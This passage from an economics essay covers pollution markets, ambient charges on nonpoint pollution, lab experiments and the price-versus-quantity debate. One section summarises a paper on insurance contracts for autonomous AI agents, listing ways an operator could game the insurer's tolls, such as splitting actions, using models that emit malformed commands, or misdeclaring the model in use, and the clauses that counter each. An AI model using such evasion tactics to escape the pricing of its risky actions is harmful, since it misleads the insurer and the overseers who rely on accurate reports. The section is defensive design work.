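*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes the later Gujarat trial, which replaced occasional visits with permanent instruments. The researchers worked with the state regulator to set up a permit market for particulates. The regulator ordered 318 large coal-burning plants in and around Surat to install devices that record emissions continuously. Of these, 162 were randomly assigned to the market, and the other 156 stayed under the old limits on the concentration of pollution in their exhaust.

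The regulator capped total emissions from the plants in the market for each period of four to six weeks. It gave the plants 80% of the permits free, in proportion to their potential emissions, and sold the other 20% in weekly auctions. Any plant without enough permits at the end of a period owed a fine that grew with the shortfall. The regulator fined a couple of plants that fell short in the first period. Greenstone and colleagues think this convinced the others that the regulator was serious.

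Plants held enough permits in 99% of cases over ten periods between September 2019 and April 2021. Only 66% had complied with the old limits at the start of the trial. Emissions were 20% to 30% lower than in the comparison group. Greenstone and colleagues estimate from 8,433 bids to buy and sell permits that the market lowered the running cost of abatement by 11% at the same level of emissions. Gujarat has since brought all the original plants into the market and opened a second one in Ahmedabad, according to The Week's *India's first pollution market cuts emissions by 30 compliance costs by 11* (2025).

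The instruments closed some loopholes in the old system. Because they record every day, a plant can't get a good reading by cleaning up only for the day of a visit. They also measure the total mass of particulates, which matters more for health than the concentration in a half-hour sample. A national panel that included one of the researchers set the technical standards, and the regulator tested the instruments at scale before the market opened.

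The estimate ranges from 20% to 30%, depending on how one fills the gaps left when the devices did not transmit. As with the US air monitors, if the regulator fills each gap with a high enough value, nobody has a reason to switch a device off.

Tampering with the readings would also distort the comparison between the groups. Both groups had the devices, but only the market plants paid according to the readings. Under the old system, Indian regulators could use such readings to decide where to inspect but not as a legal basis for penalties. Only the market plants therefore gained from a false low reading, and an undetected one would look like a genuine cut. A market like this still needs independent rechecks, much like those in the first trial.

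### One contract against five kinds of cheating

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a contract that combines most of these defences. The contract covers a company, called the operator, that lets an AI program take actions that could cause losses, such as refunding customers. An insurer charges the operator a toll for each risky action, measured against a harmless alternative called the safe default. Chen lists five ways the operator could lower its bill and a clause to counter each.

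| What the operator might do | Clause against it | What the insurer must be able to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Split one action into many small ones | The toll depends only on the account's running total | Every priced action |
| Choose the safe default after seeing the toll | The contract fixes the default in advance | The program's actual choices |
| Spread actions over several accounts | One toll on the joint total | Who controls each account |
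| Use a program whose malformed outputs never get priced | A fee for each malformed output | Each failure, and the average toll it avoids |
| Name a more reliable model than the one in use | A penalty for misreporting | Signs of the wrong model, with a known chance of detection |

The clause on accounts addresses the same problem that arose when the polluter divided its emissions. In Chen's example, the first $100 of refunds in each account is free, so an operator that splits $1,000 evenly across ten accounts pays nothing. If the insurer charges half of the combined total, the toll is $500 however the operator divides the refunds. The proof is short because the contract assumes that the operator can't hide its control of an account.

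Malformed outputs are a less familiar problem. A command that the system can't read does nothing, so a careless contract would treat it as harmless and charge no toll. The operator then gains from a faulty program whenever the average toll μ is greater than the value V of a successful action plus the cost C of a failed one. A fee of at least μ − V − C for each failure removes this gain. If the insurer doesn't know V and C, a fee of μ is enough as long as V + C isn't negative. When a command has several possible meanings, the contract also sets aside money for the most expensive one.

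Chen applies this to data from tests of real models. Kimi-K2.5 produced unreadable commands in all six runs of a small pilot and about 36% of the time in a larger test. Three other models produced none. The average toll was about 7,131. With V at 1,350 and C at 500, the operator would lose about 5,782 per step with a reliable model and only 500 with one that always failed. A fee of about 5,282 would make the two losses equal, and a higher fee would make the reliable model the better choice.

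These figures also suggest a problem with the toll itself, which is about five times the average loss from a destructive action because the insurer sets it cautiously. If the toll equalled that loss of about 1,350, it would be less than V + C and the operator would have no reason to prefer the faulty model. The high toll creates the motive for evasion that the fee then has to remove. An operator that loses 5,782 on every successful step would more likely refuse the contract. Chen separately proves that some premiums both cover the insurer's costs and make honest operators willing to join, but the proof assumes that operators gain from joining before they pay the premium.

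Chen derives the condition at the start of this section for operators who declare the wrong model. If an operator saves $200 by declaring a reliable model and running a worse one, and the insurer detects this 30% of the time, the penalty has to be at least $200/0.3, or about $667. When several lies are possible, the penalty for each declared model must cover the largest ratio of gain to detection probability among all the models the operator could be running instead. Chen proves that this is the smallest penalty that makes honesty at least as profitable as lying. The result requires every profitable lie to have some chance of detection, since no finite penalty can deter a lie that is never detected. The operator must also be able to pay the penalty, and the insurer must treat any later change of model as a new declaration.

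Under these assumptions, Chen proves that the clauses together prevent an operator from profiting by combining the five kinds of cheating. The proof doesn't cover a sixth kind, in which the operator chooses the sample of the program's past actions that the insurer uses to set the toll, and can so make the program look safer than it is. Chen leaves this problem open, but suggests that the contract require a separate sample for audits, which the operator has no part in choosing.

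## Charges on the total and limits on quantity

When rain washes fertiliser off fifty farms into one lake, the regulator can measure the phosphorus in the lake and usually knows which farms might have contributed. It can't tell how much came from each, because the runoff doesn't flow through a pipe that could be metered. Economists call this nonpoint pollution.

An obvious response is to measure the total damage and split the bill. If each firm on the river pays half of the total damage of X²/2, another unit of emissions costs each of them X/2 instead of X. The firms then emit 6.75 and 3.75 units instead of 5 and 2, and social cost rises from 73.5 to 82.7.

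Bengt Holmström analysed the same problem in 1982 for teams whose joint output is visible but whose individual efforts are not. If the members divide exactly what they produce, anyone who works harder bears the full burden of the extra effort but receives only a share of the result, so everyone does too little. He proposed no longer requiring the payments to add up to the output.

### Every firm pays for the whole

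Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, applied this idea to pollution in a conference paper that became a journal article in 1988. The regulator sets a target for the total and charges every firm for the whole excess. With a target of 7 and a rate of 7, each firm on the river pays

7 × (X − 7).

If the total is below 7, this amount is negative and the regulator pays the firm.

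One more unit costs firm 1 an extra 7 whatever firm 2 does, so firm 1 emits 5 units, as it would under an ordinary tax. By the same reasoning, firm 2 emits 2. The total is then exactly 7, and neither firm pays anything. If firm 1 emitted 6 units, it would save 6.5 in abatement costs and owe 7.

The regulator needed to know the firms' abatement costs to calculate the rate of 7. It could avoid this by charging each firm the full damage minus a fixed sum, for example X²/2 − 24.5. Each firm would then face the true marginal damage, whatever the total turned out to be. But each firm's best choice would depend on the other's emissions, which it would have to predict.

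Weather affects the measured total, and Segerson designed the charge to account for this. Suppose a wet year adds 3 units to the river's reading and a dry year removes 3, with equal probability. Each firm still expects to pay 7 × (X − 7), so its incentive doesn't change. In a dry year, however, the reading is 4 and the regulator pays each firm 21. The total payment of 42 far exceeds the 16.5 reduction in damage because each firm receives credit for the whole reduction.

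Segerson lets the regulator limit such payments by replacing some or all of the charge with a fixed penalty for exceeding the target. Suppose the last unit that firm 1 cleans up costs it 7 and lowers the chance of exceeding the target by ten percentage points. A penalty of 70 then gives it the same incentive as a rate of 7. The regulator could also combine a rate of 2 with a penalty of 50, since 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7, and would pay out only 12 in the dry year. It needs a model of how each firm's abatement affects the water to set the rate and the penalty.

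### What happens if the firms cooperate

The charge works because each firm ignores what its emissions cost the other. If the two firms act as one, they count the full 14 that another unit costs them together, and they cut too much. They emit nothing and collect 49 each, which lowers their joint cost from 49 to 14.5. But they spend 112.5 on abatement to prevent damage that would have cost far less.

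| Each firm pays | The firms act | Emissions of firms 1 and 2 | Regulator's balance | Firms' joint cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × (X − 7) | separately | 5 and 2 | 0 | 49 | 73.5 |
| 7 × (X − 7) | together | 0 and 0 | −98 | 14.5 | 112.5 |
| X²/2 − 24.5 | separately | 5 and 2 | 0 | 49 | 73.5 |
| X²/2 − 24.5 | together | 3.6 and 0.6 | −31.4 | 39.2 | 79.4 |
| 3.5 × (X − 7) | separately | 8.5 and 5.5 | +49 | 61.3 | 110.3 |
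| 3.5 × (X − 7) | together | 5 and 2 | 0 | 49 | 73.5 |

Charging for the actual damage makes cooperation less harmful, because the price falls as the river gets cleaner. Halving the rate makes cooperation harmless, but then firms that don't cooperate emit twice the efficient total. The regulator therefore has to know whether the firms cooperate. *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, by Millock and Salanié, finds that not knowing this severely limits what charges on the total can achieve. If the regulator can pay for individual monitoring, Millock and Salanié recommend a low charge on the total for groups that cooperate and an individual emissions tax for groups that don't.

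The regulator could instead charge firms when the total exceeds the target but pay them nothing when it falls below. Firms acting together then have no reason to cut the total below 7, so in the example they emit 5 and 2 units whether or not they cooperate. But if the weather shifts the reading by 3 either way, an extra unit may cost a firm nothing in a dry year, and firms acting separately let the average total rise to 10. The regulator could restore the incentive by lowering the threshold to 4, but each firm would then pay 21 a year on average even when it emitted the right amount.

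The rate also has to be right. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006), in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution*, show that a rate above the efficient one still gets the group to the target but may divide the cleanup inefficiently between firms. At a rate of 10, firm 1 could emit 7 units and firm 2 none. Firm 2 would save 8.5 in cleanup costs by emitting one unit but would owe 10, so it would keep cleaning up everything.

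### The charges in the laboratory

Spraggon (2002), in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, tested four instruments of this kind, some with fixed fines and some with a charge per unit. He found that a well-designed charge can bring a group to the target, even when the total is uncertain. But individuals often didn't make the choice that was best for society, and those who did could still face heavy fines because of what others did.

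The design of a later experiment, Spraggon (2007), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, shows how strong the temptation to cooperate can be. Six players each chose a number x, which stood for emissions. In the groups with equal players, each earned

25 − 0.002 × (100 − x)² − 0.3 × (X − 150).

Without the last term, each of the six players would choose 100, for a total of 600. The term makes 25 each player's best choice, which brings the total to the target of 150 and earns each player 13.75. If all six chose zero, each would earn 50.

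The groups didn't reach zero. Average totals were between 151 and 175 in groups of equal players and between 170 and 197 in groups where half the players had a higher maximum than the rest. What players knew about one another did not significantly affect the totals, although each condition had only three groups. In the unequal groups, the best choice for the smaller players was zero, so any mistake they made raised the total.

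A group can reach the right total while dividing the cuts inefficiently among its members. If all six members of an unequal group had chosen 25, they would have hit the target exactly but achieved only 88.9% of the possible gain, because the larger players would have cut too much and the smaller ones too little. In *The impact of information and cost heterogeneity on firm behaviour*, Spraggon (2013) again found that groups with less information reached the right total, which masked inefficiency. In his doctoral thesis, Spraggon (1999) attributed such individual deviations to a preference for equal outcomes and to mistakes.

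Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2006), in *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance*, found that communication made fixed fines more efficient but led groups to cut too much under a charge that also paid them for going below the target.

The river example suggests why the effects differ. Suppose each firm owes 60 if the total exceeds 7. Emitting 5 and 2 units is then stable, because firm 1 would save only 24.5 by not abating at all. But emitting 12 and 9 is also stable, because neither firm can bring the total down to 7 alone. Firms that talk can agree on the better of these outcomes. Under a charge of 7 × (X − 7), they don't need to talk to reach the efficient outcome, so talking only helps them collude.

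In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008), emissions were close to the optimum when players couldn't communicate and well below it when they could. Scaling down the charge restored efficiency. These results qualify the claim in the group's 2006 paper that a charge above a threshold works well whatever kind of communication players have.

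Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2016), in *Nonpoint source pollution*, tested a scaled-down charge more closely. They divided the usual rate by the number of players, so that a group would reach the optimum only by cooperating, and paid players nothing when the total fell below the target. In Strasbourg, 192 students played in groups of eight for 24 periods. The optimal group total was 64, and players who cared only about their own earnings were predicted to produce a total of 152.

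Some groups could exchange written messages for three minutes before about every fourth period. In other groups, talking cost each player 200 points, compared with the 1,044 points a player earned in a fully cooperative period. The remaining groups voted on whether to talk, and if a majority agreed, those who had voted yes paid either 10 or 200 points.

| Communication | Average total |
|---|---|
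| None | 110.1 |
| Free | 84.7 |
| Compulsory, 200 points | 91.3 |
| By vote, 10 points | 89.7 |
| By vote, 200 points | 108.6 |

Only free communication lowered emissions significantly, and even that evidence is modest (p = 0.08 when Sarr and colleagues compared group averages). Emissions tended to gradually rise again after each conversation. At the higher price for talking, groups voted to talk only once in sixteen opportunities, compared with eight times at the lower price. Firms that need to meet regularly for a charge to work may therefore not do so. However, the groups that never talked still did much better than the prediction of 152.

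Before relying on a scaled-down charge, a regulator would need evidence from real polluters. Most of these experiments used students, who had no history with one another and would not meet again as competitors. In *Towards an Understanding of The Performance of Ambient Tax Mechanisms*, Suter and Vossler (2014) studied the question with dairy farmers in upstate New York, and they stressed that such field experiments are valuable for testing policies.

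### Paying for a neighbour's pollution

Under a charge on the total, a firm can keep its own emissions to the intended level and still receive a large bill because other firms emit too much. If firm 1 emits its 5 units but firm 2 ignores the charge and emits 9, the total is 14 and each firm owes 49. Firm 1's total cost is then 73.5, compared with 59.5 under an ordinary tax. Sarr and colleagues expect this to make such charges hard to introduce.

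A regulator can soften the charge by using it only as a threat. Kathleen Segerson and JunJie Wu proposed in 2006 that the regulator first let firms meet the target voluntarily and impose the charge only if they fail. In the version Suter and colleagues tested, the charge lasts for a set number of periods and applies above a threshold lower than the target, so firms pay something even when they meet the target. With a threshold of 5, each firm on the river would owe 14 per period. Firm 1 saves 24.5 by not cleaning up in the voluntary period, so the charge has to last at least two periods to deter it.

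The threat works only if firm 1 expects firm 2 to clean up as well. If firm 2 emits 9 units, firm 1 can't meet the target alone and may as well emit 12. Suter and colleagues therefore suggest lowering the threshold by more when the group misses the target by more. In later experiments, reported in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (2010), Suter, Segerson and colleagues found that the outcome depends critically on how severe the threat is and whether players can communicate.

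A tax in Florida already depends on a group's results. According to Suter and colleagues, farmers in the Everglades Agricultural Area get a tax break if phosphorus levels there fall by more than 25%.

Charges on the total also distort decisions about whether to be in business. At the efficient outcome, firm 1 pays no charge and bears only its abatement cost of 24.5, but its presence on the river raises social cost by 53.25. If its business earns 40, it will stay open although society would be better off if it closed. Lowering the target to zero would cause the opposite error. Firm 1 would then owe 49 on top of its abatement cost, so a business earning 60 would close although it was worth keeping.

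*A Montero auction mechanism for regulating unobserved use of the commons* proposes selling licences first to deal with both collusion and these distortions. The regulator runs an auction like Montero's and then taxes any difference between the licensed total and the measured one. On the river, firm 1 would pay 28.75 for five licences and firm 2 would pay 13 for two. Firm 1's payment and abatement cost would add up to 53.25, which is what its presence costs society, so it would stay open only if its business was worth more than that. If the tax rate on the difference is 7, neither firm gains by emitting more than its licences allow.

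Choosing that rate in advance is difficult because a firm could skip the auction. Suppose the rate equals the auction price. If firm 1 stays away, firm 2 buys 4.5 licences at a price of 4.5. Firm 1 then emits 7.5 units without a licence, which costs it 33.75 in tax and about 10.1 in abatement. This total of 43.9 is less than the 53.25 it would bear by bidding honestly. Firm 2 also owes 33.75 in tax, although it emitted only what it had paid for. The tax on the difference therefore has to make both skipping the auction and excess emissions unprofitable. Paying firms when total emissions fall below the licensed amount would also bring back the incentive to cut emissions to zero together.

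### When a limit does better than a price

All these charges are meant to produce a particular total, and a regulator could instead impose that total as a limit. Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper compares a fixed price with a fixed quantity when the regulator is unsure of abatement costs. If the regulator misjudges those costs, a price leads to the wrong quantity and a limit leads to the wrong cost. The limit is better if marginal damage rises more steeply than marginal abatement cost, because a mistake in the quantity is then the more serious one, and the price is better if marginal damage rises less steeply.

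On the river, suppose both firms' unpriced emissions are either 3 units higher than expected (15 and 12) or 3 units lower (9 and 6), with equal probability. Under a tax of 7, total emissions are 13 in the high case and 2 in the low case, where firm 2 stops emitting. Under a cap of 7 with tradable permits, the total is always 7, but the cost of the last unit cleaned up is 10 in the high case and 4 in the low case. Average social cost is 89 with the tax and 82.5 with the cap. If each unit did damage of 7 regardless of the total, the tax would always equal the damage per unit, and average social cost would be 98.25 with the tax and 107 with the cap.

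Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell objected in 2002 that this comparison allows only one fixed tax rate. A schedule of rates that rises with the damage can do better than both. Montero's auction does so on the river, where it would bring average social cost to 79.5. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, accepts this point and asks what a regulator should do if it could use any schedule but doesn't know which agents do the most harm.

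Kang writes mostly about consumers whose purchases affect other people, but the model also fits plants that benefit from emitting. Plants differ in how much they gain from emissions and in how much harm each unit does. The regulator knows how the gains vary across plants and the average harm per unit, μ, but not whether the plants that gain most also do the most harm per unit. It judges each policy by the lowest welfare that could result. The argument for a ceiling has four steps.

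1. Asking plants about their harm is useless because, like the factories with the safe and the risky line, they care only about their own gains. The regulator can therefore only distinguish plants by those gains, and a plant that gains more from emitting will never choose to emit less than one that gains less.
2. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the plants that emit most. Average harm is then μ multiplied by the highest emissions of any plant.
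3. The policy's guaranteed welfare is therefore the plants' average gain minus μ × q_max, where q_max is that highest level. Restricting a plant that emits less than q_max reduces its gain without improving the guarantee.
4. The best policy is thus a ceiling that leaves every plant below it alone. The regulator lowers the ceiling until another small reduction would cost the restricted plants, averaged over all plants, exactly μ per unit.

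Suppose half the plants would emit 12 units if unregulated and the other half 9, their marginal gains fall as on the river, and μ is 1. The best ceiling is 10. It costs each large plant 2 at the margin, or 1 on average across all plants. In the worst case, where all the harm comes from the large plants, the average social cost per plant is 11 with the ceiling, 11.5 with a tax of 1 and 12 with no regulation. If all the harm comes from the small plants, the ceiling does worst, with a cost of 10, compared with 8.5 with the tax and 9 with no regulation.

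Kang proves that a uniform tax equal to μ, rather than a ceiling, is the best policy if the regulator knows that plants with more to gain do no more harm per unit than others. The harm then cannot be concentrated on the largest emitters, and the worst case is that every plant does the average harm. In the example, the tax guarantees an average cost of 10, while the ceiling guarantees 10.5. If the regulator knows instead that plants with more to gain do more harm per unit, the ceiling remains the best policy. For activities with beneficial effects, such as vaccination, the best policy when the correlation is unknown is a minimum quantity instead of a maximum.

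Kang applies the same reasoning to a whole industry whose costs and damage are uncertain. The river figures show the effect of correlation when average damage is 7 per unit and each firm's unpriced emissions are 3 units above or below expectations.

| Damage per unit | Average social cost, tax of 7 | Average social cost, cap of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | 98.25 | 107 |
| 14 when unpriced emissions are high, 0 when low | 136.75 | 107 |
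| 0 when unpriced emissions are high, 14 when low | 59.75 | 107 |

The cap costs 107 no matter when the damage is greatest, because the total never changes. The tax can cost much less or much more, so a regulator that considers only the worst case will choose the cap. Because damage is proportional to emissions, Weitzman's rule would favour the tax here if cost and damage were unrelated. The disagreement comes from what the regulator knows and how cautious it is.

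This supports limits in practice only to the extent that such caution is reasonable. A regulator with good data on which plants do the most harm can usually do better with prices. Even a credible maximum for the harm per unit makes the worst case milder, because a few plants then can't cause all the harm. A loose maximum, however, changes the best policy little. Kang adds that the result is no reason for regulators to neglect opportunities to learn more. The model assumes that the regulator knows the average harm, and it doesn't include enforcement of the ceiling.

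### Measuring compliance with a limit

A regulator can't enforce a limit without measuring emissions, so firms still have a reason to falsify the readings. Tampering can do more harm to the river under a limit than under a tax. Suppose hiding f units from the meter costs firm 1 f², as before. Under a tax of 7, it hides 3.5 units but still emits only 5. Under a limit of 5 units, it gains from hiding emissions only if it emits more, so it adds one unit to the river for each unit it hides. It hides about 2.3 units and emits 7.3. If firm 2 emits 2 units, damage rises from 24.5 to 43.6. Social cost is about the same under both rules, 84.4 with the limit and 85.75 with the tax, but the farm bears more of it under the limit.

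Measuring only the total replaces many meters with one downstream station, which the regulator can guard more easily. But a falsely low reading there lowers every firm's bill. At a rate of 7, lowering the reading by one unit saves the two firms 14 together, and would save fifty firms 350.

Some limits are easier to check than a tax bill. Kang cites work by Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer arguing that quantity restrictions can make violations easier to detect. A complete ban is the clearest case, because an inspector only has to find discharge, not measure it. But on the river, a ban would raise social cost from 73.5 to 112.5, so a regulator with even a mediocre meter would do better to use the meter than to impose a ban.
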